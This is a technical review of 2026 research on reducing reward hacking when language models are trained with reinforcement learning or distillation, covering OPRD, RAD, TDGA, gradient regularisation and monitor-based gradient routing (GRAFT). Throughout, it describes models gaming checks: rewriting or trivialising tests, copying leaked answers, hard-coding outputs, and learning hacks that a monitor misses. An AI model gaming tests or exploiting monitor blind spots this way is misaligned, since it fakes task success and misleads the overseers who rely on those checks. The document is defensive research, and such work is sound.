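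The hard limit and the heavier penalty produced about the same number of sound solutions, since the 0.2-point difference is one problem in 500. The hard limit left fewer unsound passes, but the judge still rejected a quarter of the answers that passed. Some of the rejected answers may be genuine but flawed attempts rather than copied tests. Zimmer and colleagues checked 60 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with them all, but all 60 concerned mathematics.

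Zimmer and colleagues did not do a clean run with the tests hidden, so it is unclear how much of the task the student could have learned. They also do not report how often the teacher copies tests when it can see them, which matters because the optimum depends directly on the teacher's probability of hacking. A limited search found no other experiment that combines a hackable reward with distillation from a separate teacher, and none in which the teacher was first shown not to hack.

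## Using the teacher only as a direction for the student's own gradient

A penalty makes the student trade reward against resemblance to the teacher, which lowers task performance whenever the student could have surpassed the teacher. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this loss by using the teacher as a source of directions. Most keep the reward as the only goal, compare the student's policy gradient with a direction taken from the teacher, and enlarge or remove the gradient's component along that direction.

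### On-Policy Reverse Distillation

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, wanted a large model to learn faster with help from a smaller one that had already been through reinforcement learning. Their method, OPRD, works on *logits*, the scores (one for each token in the vocabulary) that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. The student writes responses, and a *verifier*, a program that checks answers or runs tests, rewards them. At each token, the policy gradient with respect to the logits is

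$$g_t=A_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})=A_t\,\big(e_{y_t}-\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big),$$

where $z_t$ is the list of logits and $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 at the sampled token and 0 everywhere else. With a positive advantage, this raises the logit of the sampled token and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

The direction comes from the teacher shift. The training code runs the teacher and its earlier version, both frozen, over the student's text. It subtracts one set of logits from the other and scales the result to length one:

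$$\Delta_t=\mathcal{C}\big(z_T-z_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad d_t=\frac{\Delta_t}{\lVert\Delta_t\rVert}.$$

The operation $\mathcal{C}$ subtracts the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change any probability. Scaling to length one discards the size of the shift, so a token where the teacher's training changed almost nothing still gets a direction of length one.

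Next, the code measures how far the student's gradient points along that direction, $u_t=d_t\cdot g_t$, and adds a multiple of this component to the gradient:

$$\tilde g_t=g_t+\lambda_t\,u_t\,d_t.$$

OPRD multiplies the part of the gradient along $d_t$ by $1+\lambda_t$ and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in generalized on-policy distillation.) The reward alone determines the sign of $u_t$, so OPRD strengthens the push along $d_t$ whether the reward moves the student toward the tokens that the teacher learned to favour or away from them.

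Where $u_t$ is positive, $\lambda_t$ has its full value from the start, by default 0.5. Where $u_t$ is negative, $\lambda_t$ rises from zero to the full value over a warm-up that lasts 30 of the 150 updates for mathematics and 75 for logic puzzles. Park and colleagues use this delay because the reward covers a whole response, so a correct answer also reinforces any bad steps it contains. Early in training, a weak student's responses contain many such steps, and departures from the teacher are more likely to be mistakes.

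They compared OPRD with GRPO, on-policy distillation and KDRL. KDRL is the combined objective from the previous section, and they lowered its teacher weight to zero during training. The teachers had 3 to 8 billion parameters and the students 7 to 14 billion. Each trained student's score is an average over five checkpoints, so it reflects how fast the student learned as well as its final quality.

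| Task | Teacher | Student before training | GRPO | On-policy distillation | KDRL | OPRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| Code | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 |

On-policy distillation improved quickly and then levelled off near the teacher's score, while OPRD kept improving. On one type of logic puzzle, a student reached about 88% with a teacher that solved only 29%. OPRD also did better when the teacher was the larger model. It needs two frozen models instead of one, which made each training step 12% slower than with GRPO.

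The mathematics result probably overstates the gain. Park and colleagues had switched off the student's reasoning mode, but they note that long responses may partly bring it back. With base models, where this effect is weaker, OPRD averaged 24.3%, KDRL 22.2% and GRPO 20.9%. They trained each method only once per task because repeated runs required too much compute, so the differences between methods partly reflect chance.

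### When the signals are biased

None of these tasks had a deliberate loophole, but Park and colleagues studied a milder problem. The student's gradient and the teacher shift can both contain tendencies unrelated to the task, such as a preference for long responses. If they share such a tendency, OPRD amplifies it.

Amplifying only the agreements makes this worse. Write $\lambda_+$ for the strength used when $u_t$ is positive and $\lambda_-$ for the strength used when it is negative. The amount that OPRD adds along the teacher's direction is then

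$$c_t=\frac{\lambda_++\lambda_-}{2}\,u_t+\frac{\lambda_+-\lambda_-}{2}\,|u_t|.$$

If the two strengths are equal, random agreements and disagreements cancel over many tokens. If $\lambda_-$ is zero, the last term stays positive even when $u_t$ averages zero, so training drifts steadily along the teacher's direction whether or not this helps with the task. In an experiment with only the positive branch active, scores rose fast, responses grew towards the length limit, and scores then began to fall. With only the negative branch active, responses shrank and scores dropped to nearly zero. OPRD therefore ends its warm-up with the two strengths equal.

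The choice of reference model also matters. On the Color Cube puzzle, the teacher had written much longer responses before its own reinforcement learning than after it, so the shift contained a strong push towards brevity. The student followed this push, improved quickly at first, and stalled at 52.5%, below GRPO and KDRL. When Park and colleagues replaced the reference with a checkpoint from step 30 of the teacher's training, when its responses were already short, the student reached 89.5%. A similar change on another puzzle, Binary Matrix, raised the score from 81.5% to 96.0%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of length, because changing the reference also changes the rest of the shift.

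A tendency to hack could enter the shift in the same way. If a teacher had learned to rewrite tests during its own training, its shift would favour rewriting them. The reward and the shift would then both favour the hack, and OPRD would amplify it from the first update.

### The hack remains an optimum

A *stationary point* is a state of the student in which the gradient is zero, so that training no longer changes it. OPRD multiplies $g_t$ by the matrix $I+\lambda_t d_t d_t^{\top}$, which is invertible, so $\tilde g_t$ is zero exactly when $g_t$ is zero. The adjusted gradient also never works against the original one:

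$$g_t\cdot\tilde g_t=\lVert g_t\rVert^2+\lambda_t u_t^2\;\ge\;\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

To first order, a small step along the adjusted gradient gains at least as much reward as a plain gradient step at the same learning rate. Park and colleagues prove this for the logits of a fixed response, but they point out that it may not hold for a neural network's parameters, where contributions from different tokens can cancel.

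When the verifier is sound, a mediocre teacher does no lasting harm, because the teacher affects how fast the student learns but not where the reward is highest. This explains how a student could reach 88% with a teacher that scored 29%.

The same property is a defect when the verifier can be hacked. A policy that always rewrites the test earns full reward, so it is an optimum of the proxy reward, and it remains one under OPRD. Once every attempt at a puzzle is a hack, $g_t$ is zero and so is its projection. The teacher then has no influence, whereas a KL penalty would still push the student away from the hack. Park and colleagues saw this problem without hacking when a small student failed nearly every logic puzzle. OPRD, GRPO and KDRL all stayed below 20%, while on-policy distillation, which needs no reward, reached 40.5%.

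Before that point, OPRD can make the student learn the hack faster. If an honest teacher's training made test rewriting less likely, the gradient from a successful hack points against the teacher shift. OPRD treats that gradient as a discovery beyond the teacher and strengthens it once the warm-up has begun.

### One rewarded hack in numbers

To compare the alternatives, suppose the student chooses among three tokens, solve, hack and fail, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. It samples hack and receives an advantage of 1, so the gradient on the three logits is $g=(-0.2,\,0.9,\,-0.7)$. The teacher's training made solve more likely and hack less likely, which gives the direction $d=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$.

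The component of $g$ along $d$ is $u=-1.1/\sqrt2$, so $u\,d=(-0.55,\,0.55,\,0)$. Amplification with $\lambda=1$ adds this vector to $g$. Subtracting it instead removes the conflict between reward and teacher. Park and colleagues refer to this subtraction as "gradient surgery", a technique for training one model on several tasks whose gradients conflict. A third option is to drop the sample. The percentages below come from adding each update to the logits once.

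| Update | Change in logits (solve, hack, fail) | Solve | Hack | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample dropped | (0, 0, 0) | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | (−0.2, 0.9, −0.7) | 21.6% | 32.5% | 45.9% |
| Amplified, $\lambda=1$ | (−0.75, 1.45, −0.7) | 10.9% | 49.1% | 40.0% |
| Conflict removed | (0.35, 0.35, −0.7) | 36.7% | 18.4% | 44.9% |

Amplification makes hacking far more likely than the plain gradient does, and it halves the chance of an honest solution. Removing the conflict works much better, but hacking still rises from 10% to 18%. The teacher's direction reflects only the difference between hacking and solving, so the remaining gradient makes both more likely and failing less likely. The student keeps its ratio of two solutions to one hack.

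This helps little on a puzzle the student can't solve. If the student hacks 10% of the time and fails 90%, removing the same conflict still lets the hack's logit rise relative to the logit for failing, at three quarters of the usual rate. A direction that places the hack below both solving and failing, $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$, does better. In the original example, removing the conflict with this direction leaves $(0.25,\,0,\,-0.25)$, and hacking rises only to 11%.

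Removing one component from the student's gradient cannot make a sampled hack less likely, whichever direction is removed. The original gradient is, by definition, the direction that raises the hack's probability fastest. What remains after the removal either still points partly the same way or is zero, so the hack becomes more likely or, at best, stays equally likely. Making it less likely requires a separate term from the teacher, such as the penalty.

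Dropping the sample avoids reinforcing the hack, but the student learns nothing from it either. It still hacks 10% of the time and has learned nothing about solving the puzzle. (A monitor can also route the hack's gradient to separate parameters, which the next section describes.)

Every number in the example would be the same if the hack were instead a correct solution that the teacher would not have written. Amplification would then be the right choice, because it would help the student learn that solution, while removal would slow the learning. Because the gradient and the teacher's direction are identical in the two cases, no rule that uses only them can amplify new solutions and remove hacks. OPRD handles both cases by treating the reward as correct.

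Two related methods share this design choice. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from a token-by-token score derived from the teacher. Within each group of responses to a prompt, it computes the correlation between the teacher's total score for a response and the verifier's reward. The student follows the teacher's scores if the correlation is positive and moves against them if it is negative. If a group contains fifteen failures that the teacher scores equally and one hack that the verifier rewards but the teacher scores lower, the correlation is −1, so training reverses the teacher's scores. The reward only marked the whole response as a success, but the reversed scores most strongly reinforce the tokens that made it a hack.

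In *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026), the task reward sets the sign of each update and the teacher affects only its size. A teacher used this way could weaken the push towards a rewarded hack but not reverse it. The paper also reports that, of the largest 10% of disagreements between teacher and student, 82% fell in the most uncertain quarter of token positions, so a large disagreement is often a poor guide to which token matters.

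### A trusted subspace from clean data

The direction can also come from honest examples of the task, without a second model. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, using a method they call *trusted-direction gradient alignment* (TDGA). Unlike OPRD, TDGA was designed for reward hacking and tested on a reward with a known loophole.

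TDGA begins with a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. For each weight matrix in the model, these steps produce a change $\Delta W$, which a singular value decomposition splits into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and writes one pattern $u_i$ into its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. TDGA keeps the $K$ strongest output patterns, where $K$ is the *rank*, and collects them as the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, it replaces the gradient $G$ of that weight matrix with

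$$G^{\parallel}=U\Lambda U^{\top}G,\qquad \Lambda=\operatorname{diag}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j}.$$

The product $U^{\top}G$ gives the gradient's component along each trusted output pattern. The weights $\alpha_i$ are larger for the patterns that changed more during clean training, and multiplying the weighted components by $U$ gives the update. TDGA discards the rest of the gradient, including any part that came from correct answers. With $K=1$, each matrix can change its output along only one pattern. A larger $K$ lets the student learn more, but the extra patterns may also let it learn a hack.

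Deng and colleagues were motivated by a comparison between a clean run and one that hacked. For each weight matrix, they found the strongest output pattern in the total change up to step 20 and again up to step 80, and measured the cosine similarity between the two. The similarity was around 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where it sometimes fell below 0.1 in the worst layers. They interpret hacking as a drift away from a stable direction of learning. The measurement fits that view, but it does not show that the drift causes the hacking. The student discovered the loophole between these two checkpoints or shortly before, and we would expect a model that switches from learning one behaviour to another to change direction.

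For the main test, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 24,000 mathematics problems. They took the loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which studies how to detect hacks that leave no trace in a model's written reasoning. Each prompt includes the answer, presented as the problem's ID number, so the student can copy it and write plausible reasoning around it. They measured true reward on problems whose prompts did not include the answer.

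| Method | True reward after one epoch | After two epochs | Highest during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

Plain reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, and by the end of the second pass through the training problems, the student could no longer solve anything without the leaked answer. All three versions of TDGA kept a true reward above 0.5. The differences between ranks are too small to interpret, because the standard error is about 0.013 with 1,498 evaluation problems and one answer to each.

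The two-epoch column makes ranks 5 and 10 look safer than they are. Deng and colleagues say that ranks 5 and 10 remained unhacked until step 200, while rank 1 had not reached the hacking regime by step 400. If the batch size counts responses, their settings imply 2,048 responses per step (eight for each of 256 problems), and two epochs take about 190 steps. The two-epoch scores therefore describe the students just before step 200. For ranks 5 and 10, the results are evidence that hacking was delayed, and only rank 1 avoided it for the whole experiment.

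The results also don't show how much task performance TDGA preserved. The table has no row for the starting model or for a clean run, so a true reward of 0.52 could be most of the available gain or very little of it. A comparison with a lower learning rate would also help, because a method that discards most of the gradient may delay hacking partly by slowing all learning. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary. They presented it at a workshop and tested one small model, one dataset and one type of loophole.

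The projection ignores sign, a weakness the experiment doesn't resolve. Replacing a pattern $u_i$ with $-u_i$ leaves $U\Lambda U^{\top}$ unchanged, so the projection lets through an update that exactly reverses what clean training taught as well as one that continues it. TDGA also doesn't constrain the input side of the update. If a trusted output pattern helps the model write down a final number, for example, reinforcement learning could still attach that pattern to the problem ID. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter separately, which can move the update partly back out of the trusted subspace.

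TDGA also needs enough examples free of the loophole to compute the subspace, and these are easier to get when the developer knows the loophole. The examples must closely resemble the task, because the student can learn only within the output patterns they produced.

### Why flat optima did not prevent the hack

The rival methods in this test start from a different idea, that a hack tends to sit on a narrow peak of the proxy reward. On such a peak, a small change in the parameters would lose much of the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore subtracts a penalty on the size of the gradient:

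$$\max_\theta\; J_1(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J_1(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $J_1$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training approximates the extra term by comparing the gradient at two nearby settings of the parameters. Sharpness-aware training pursues the same goal by computing its update at a nearby setting where the model does worse. Neither method uses a teacher.

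Gradient regularisation worked well against a different hack. Students of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned primary-school mathematics from the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which the smaller student learned to exploit by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The smaller student's true accuracy ended at 20.7% without regularisation, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation. Ordinary training with an exact answer check reached 52.1%, so gradient regularisation closed about two thirds of the gap. For the larger student, it raised accuracy from 1.9% to 67.8%, close to the 72.9% from the exact check.

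The same work warns that the method may favour peaks that are flat but wrong. Copying a leaked answer is plausibly one of these, because it works on every problem and doesn't depend on an odd string of symbols that a small change would spoil. Once the student copies every time, the gradient is zero and the penalty has nothing left to reduce. This would explain why gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware training slowed the hack in the TDGA test but did not stop it. However, the test reports only one result for each method, and a stronger penalty might have delayed the hack for longer.

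### Weighting the teacher by its effect on reward

In *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles by taking the update from the teacher and using the reward to set how much of it to apply at each token. They start from the premise that a strong teacher's preferences include habits of style and length that don't help with the task, so a student that copies every preference may not improve at it or may even get worse.

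The method, RAD, gives token $t$ a weight $w_t$ in the distillation loss. It would be ideal to choose the weights that produce the highest reward at the end of training, but that would mean training a student for every choice. RAD looks one step ahead instead:

1. The student writes responses and the teacher scores their tokens.
2. The training code takes a temporary step on the distillation loss, with the same starting weight $c$ for every token.
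3. The temporary student, with parameters $\theta^+$, answers a separate batch of problems, and their rewards give an estimate of the reward gradient.
4. The code scores each token by how much a larger weight on it would have raised that reward.
5. It adjusts the weights, discards the temporary student, and takes the real step from the original parameters.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the score and the new weight are

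$$I_t=-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla J_R(\theta^+),\,\nabla\ell_t(\theta)\big\rangle,\qquad w_t=\operatorname{clip}\big(c+\gamma I_t,\;c-1,\;c+1\big).$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward, $\ell_t$ is the distillation loss at token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a learning rate for the weights. The score is positive when imitating the teacher at this token would also raise the reward. The main experiments use $c=0$, which allows weights from −1 to 1. A negative weight moves the student away from the teacher.

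With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with RAD averaged 39.1% on six sets of competition mathematics. The next-best method, generalized on-policy distillation, reached 32.6%, while on-policy distillation reached 31.1% and GRPO 24.5%. A 4-billion-parameter student that scored 52.4% before training reached 59.8% with RAD, compared with 57.3% with GRPO and 53.1% with on-policy distillation. Because RAD generates two batches of responses per step, Chen and colleagues trained the other methods for twice as many steps. On a coding benchmark, RAD scored 8.7 points higher than the next-best method with the smaller student and 6.4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter student from another model family.

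The 1.7-billion-parameter student's results depended heavily on the scores. On four of the mathematics sets, it averaged 32.7% with RAD after 100 steps. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response reduced this to 6.4%, and reversing the sign of every score reduced it to 0.4%. Chen and colleagues also tried allowing only weights between 0 and 1, so that training could disregard the teacher but never push the student away from it. The average was then 25.0%, so the negative weights accounted for almost eight points.

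Negative weights would be the main danger with a hackable reward. Chen and colleagues used only rewards that a program could check, and left learned and non-verifiable rewards to future work. Suppose the temporary student's responses include successful test rewrites, so that the estimated reward gradient favours them. At the token where the original student begins a rewrite, an honest teacher's signal makes the rewrite less likely. Following that signal would lower the reward, so the token's score and weight are both negative. The student then moves away from the teacher and towards the hack.

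This push gets stronger as the teacher becomes less likely to hack. A teacher that almost never hacks gives the best protection under a KL penalty, but the strongest push towards the hack when the weights are reversed. The gradient of $\ell_t$ is $1+\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_T)$ times the direction that raises the token's log-probability. If the student begins a rewrite with probability 0.1 and the teacher with probability 0.001, this factor is 5.6. At a weight of −1, the update then pushes towards the hack 5.6 times as hard as an ordinary policy gradient with an advantage of 1, before any scaling of the loss. If the teacher's probability is one in a million, the factor is 12.5.

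Limiting the weights to between 0 and 1 would prevent this reversal. The weight at the critical token could then fall no lower than zero, and since RAD has no separate policy gradient, nothing would directly reinforce the hack there. The rewards could still favour the hack indirectly by affecting which of the teacher's other preferences the student learns. In the mathematics experiment, this limit lowered performance by almost eight points.

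RAD uses rewards only to set the weights, and it takes those rewards from a separate batch of problems, so the rest of the training data needs no reward. A developer worried about loopholes could fill the separate batch with problems whose tests the student cannot overwrite. The weights would then favour the parts of the teacher's signal that help with honest solutions. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would be most useful when secure problems are scarce, because a developer with enough of them could train on them directly.

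## Letting a monitor decide which parameters learn from a sample

A monitor gives only a verdict on each response, with no token probabilities for the student to match and no gradient direction to follow. The obvious ways to use these verdicts, subtracting reward from flagged responses or dropping them from the batch, work badly when the monitor has a blind spot.

Suppressing the hacks that a monitor flags can strengthen the push towards hacks that it misses. Suppose the student makes sixteen attempts at a hard puzzle. Thirteen fail and earn nothing, two contain a hack that the monitor flags, and one contains a hack that it misses. Each hack earns 1 point, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of about +2.1. If a penalty cancels the point for the two flagged hacks, the unflagged hack becomes the only success in its group and its advantage rises to +3.9. Dropping the flagged responses from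 the group instead raises it to +3.6.

If the monitor missed hacks at random, every hack would risk the penalty, and a large enough penalty would make hacking lower the student's expected reward. Misses are a bigger problem when they depend on something the student can learn to control. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call the resulting policy "monitor-exploiting". They cite earlier work in which students trained against a language-model judge learned hacks too subtle for the judge to catch, or learned to impersonate it.

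### Routing the gradient

A developer can instead leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor's verdict to choose which parameters learn from the response. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, which multiplies gradients by masks that depend on the data. A mask of 1 lets the gradient reach a part of the network, and a mask of 0 blocks it. In the recipe described in the accompanying post, the developer adds new components to a model, sends the updates from unwanted data to those components during training, and then deletes the components.

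The technique can tolerate some missing labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a variant to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and reports that unlabelled examples of unwanted material mostly updated the parameters reserved for it. Researchers call this effect *absorption*. It may happen because those parameters already contain the relevant features, so training strengthens those features instead of building new ones elsewhere. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that a routed design did better with partial labels than a rival design, but says this benefit needs further study.

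Both works use fixed training data. In reinforcement learning, the student generates its own data, so it can discover and exploit a systematic gap in the labels.

### GRAFT step by step

Ward and colleagues adapted routing to this setting in a method they call GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning). It freezes the original model and adds two equally large sets of new neurons to the feed-forward block of every layer. The *retain adapter* is meant to learn the task and the *forget adapter* is meant to learn the hacks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count, and neither affects the output when training begins. Each training step then has four parts:

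1. With both adapters on, the student attempts problems in the hackable environment, and the proxy reward scores them as usual.
2. The monitor flags some of the responses.
3. Unflagged responses update both adapters. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, with their gradient doubled.
4. With only the retain adapter on, the student attempts problems in a separate *anchor* environment without the loophole, and these update only the retain adapter.

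After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys the rest. If $L(S)$ is the summed GRPO loss over a set of responses $S$, and $U$, $F$ and $A$ are the unflagged, flagged and anchor responses, the gradients for the two adapters are

$$g_{\text{retain}}=\frac1N\nabla_{\theta_R}\big[L(U)+L(A)\big],\qquad g_{\text{forget}}=\frac1N\nabla_{\theta_F}\big[L(U)+2L(F)\big],$$

where $N$ is the total number of responses.

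Doubling the gradient of a flagged hack keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. A flagged hack updates only one adapter, whereas without routing it would update two. If its gradient stayed the same size, the student would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, the bias that routing is supposed to avoid. The Adam optimiser would partly undo the doubling, because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. GRAFT therefore computes this estimate from the unmasked, undoubled gradient.

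GRAFT also changes the advantage formula. It subtracts the average reward of the unflagged responses in the group, instead of the average over all responses, and still divides by the standard deviation of the whole group. Suppose a group contains four flagged hacks, two correct solutions and ten failures, and each hack or solution earns 1 point. Under the usual formula, each solution has an advantage of +1.3 and each failure −0.8. The retain adapter trains only on the twelve unflagged responses, whose advantages add up to −5.2, so on balance training makes those responses less likely. With the new baseline, each solution gets +1.7 and each failure −0.3, and the sum is zero. As a side effect, if only one response in a group is unflagged, its advantage is zero, even if it is the only honest solution.

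In the hackable environment, the student always writes with both adapters on, so without the anchor updates, nothing in training would directly optimise the model the developer plans to deploy.

### A monitor that knows one kind of hack

The main test of GRAFT used Countdown-Code, an environment built on a number game. The student receives some integers and a target (44, 19 and 35 to make 98, for example) and must find an expression that reaches the target using each integer once. It writes both the code for its solution and the code that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes the test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that each integer appears once, or by replacing the problem with an easier one. Ward and colleagues gave the monitor perfect detection of tests that always pass and no ability to detect other cheats.

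The student was Qwen3-8B, which first went through a short supervised phase so that it would find the hacks more consistently in training. After that phase, it hacked 4.7% of the time. With no intervention during training, it learned to trivialise the test on most attempts. In two of three runs, the rate at which it solved problems honestly fell far below its starting level.

A reward penalty eliminated trivial tests, but the student instead learned to remove the integer check in about 26% of its responses. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference. A developer who knew only about trivial tests would have measured a hack rate of zero. When Ward and colleagues chose the best baseline model using only what such a developer could measure, they picked a penalised model that hacked 28% of the time.

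With both adapters on, the GRAFT student wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of responses. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacks of every kind to nearly zero, or 1.6% on average over eight runs. The deployed student solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version of the environment where hacking was impossible. (An appendix gives scores of 79.2% and 60.2%, a slightly larger gain.)

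Ward and colleagues also trained both adapters on every response, without using the monitor, and then deleted one. This student solved about as many puzzles as the GRAFT student but still hacked 22% of the time, so the drop in hacking came from the monitor's routing. The anchor environment, a set of LeetCode problems, doesn't explain the gain in puzzle score. Training on it alone improved the score only slightly, and GRAFT without it still reached 77.8% and hacked 0.4% of the time.

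Two other methods encourage hacking during training and stop afterwards. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction, and preventative steering adds a vector associated with hacking to the student's activations. Both left some hacking and had lower solve rates than GRAFT. But in an environment where only half the prompts allowed hacks, every method reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking. Ward and colleagues do not report a clean run on the puzzles, so the share of the available improvement that GRAFT preserved is unknown.

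They also tested the trained student on a hackable version of LeetCode. With both adapters on, it hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, which it could not have learned to do on Countdown. Deleting the forget adapter reduced this to 9.9%, just below the starting model's 11.5%, so the adapter had apparently learned something broader than one specific hack. But the effect depended on the prompt's format. In four of five variants that looked less like the training prompts, the student hacked no more than usual with the adapter on, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

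### Why unflagged hacks can disappear too

GRAFT does not keep unflagged hacks out of the retain adapter. They earn full reward and update both adapters, so the deployed student could learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the student may never explore such hacks, because once it has learned a flagged hack that earns full reward, an unflagged one would not increase its reward. This explanation fits Countdown, where the unflagged kinds never became common, but not some of their smaller experiments, in which the student kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

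In those cases, the forget adapter may have learned a general tendency to hack. With both adapters on, the student would then already assign high probability to unflagged hacks, so training on them would change little. Alternatively, the remaining updates may mostly strengthen features in the forget adapter, as expected under absorption. The evidence for absorption here is weak, because in exploratory runs Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in gradient size between adapters that earlier work on routing had reported.

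The smaller experiments used a 135-million-parameter student in six simple environments. In one, the student answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flaw in the reward gave an extra 0.1 points for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor recognised all of these words except "indeed", and a penalised student learned to write "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, penalties and filtering both left high rates of unflagged hacking, while GRAFT had the least hacking of any training method and still improved on the starting model's task performance.

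These environments were too simple to have a separate anchor task, so Ward and colleagues used the same environment for the anchor updates, with a penalty on flagged responses. The monitor therefore did influence the reward, but on only a fifth of the samples. The anchors were also more important than on Countdown. Without them, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in another.

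GRAFT often learned less of the task than a penalised student did. One possible reason is that honest solutions update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter removes some of what the student learned about the task. The problem is worse when the student hacks on every attempt, because training then has no honest solutions to reinforce. In one version of a list-sorting task, the student copied the unsorted list even on prompts where this earned nothing extra, and GRAFT could not recover. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile again.

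GRAFT led to fewer hacks than a penalty at every detection rate tested, even when the monitor flagged only one in ten detectable hacks. Which hacks the monitor recognises can matter more than how many it flags. When Ward and colleagues swapped the recognised and unrecognised words in an addition task, the deployed GRAFT student hacked about 60% of the time. The experiments don't vary how often a monitor flags honest work. Each false alarm would send a correct solution to the forget adapter, and the deployed student would lose whatever it had learned from that solution.

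Ward and colleagues used simple rule-based monitors and deliberately chose settings where penalties fail. They did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments covered only single responses, not agents working over many turns. They suggest choosing between routing and penalties by weighing the risk of policies that exploit the monitor against the benefit of more effective learning. A developer with several monitors could use some for routing and others for penalties.

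### Routing recorded hacks

In a larger test, Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recordings of stronger models doing coding tasks with a terminal. Half of the recordings contained hacks. They labelled a random 20% of the hacks and routed only those to the forget adapter, then tested the student on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders.

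When the prompt told the student to look for exploits, the GRAFT student hacked in none of 99 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The untrained model hacked about 30% of the time, as did a model trained on data from which every hack had been removed. GRAFT produced correct solutions at the same rate as the model trained on the filtered data. Training both adapters without routing and then deleting one gave a hack rate of around 80%. Ward and colleagues add that ignoring an instruction to hack is not always desirable, since it means disobeying the user.

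With an ordinary prompt, GRAFT's advantage mostly disappeared. Nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run. The labels were also missing at random, which is easier to handle than a systematic blind spot, and a student imitating fixed recordings cannot adapt its hacks to the monitor.

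### Replacing labels with a direction

Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent blog post that tried to do without labelled hacks. Its author took about 20 pairs of responses, one hacking and one clean, and averaged the difference between the model's internal activations on the two. A new response whose activations pointed strongly along this hack-minus-clean direction was meant to go to the forget adapter without being labelled. The experiments used a lower-compute version of the LeetCode setup of Wong and colleagues, with the same Qwen3-4B student.

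In the first attempt, routing reduced the deployed student's hack rate from 32.3% to zero. But so did a placebo direction computed from text about vampires and text about werewolves, and a random direction reduced it to 9.4%. To save time, the author had inserted four ready-made hacks, written by another model, into each early batch, but no ready-made correct solutions. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the inserted text from the student's own, so the router did not have to detect hacking itself.

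The next test measured how well the directions identified hacks in responses the student had written. It used an F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that are flagged), weighted towards precision. None of the directions computed without labels exceeded 0.45. In the space of weight gradients, the placebo scored 0.37, while hand-written pairs of hacking and clean code scored 0.19. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69, so part of the problem is using a single direction.

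Another variant had no router and used the direction only to set the starting values of the two adapters. One started out pointing towards hacking and the other away from it, in the hope that each would attract the matching updates. With both adapters on, the student hacked 52.9% of the time. Deleting the hack-initialised adapter reduced this to 19.5%, with a solve rate of 17.2%.

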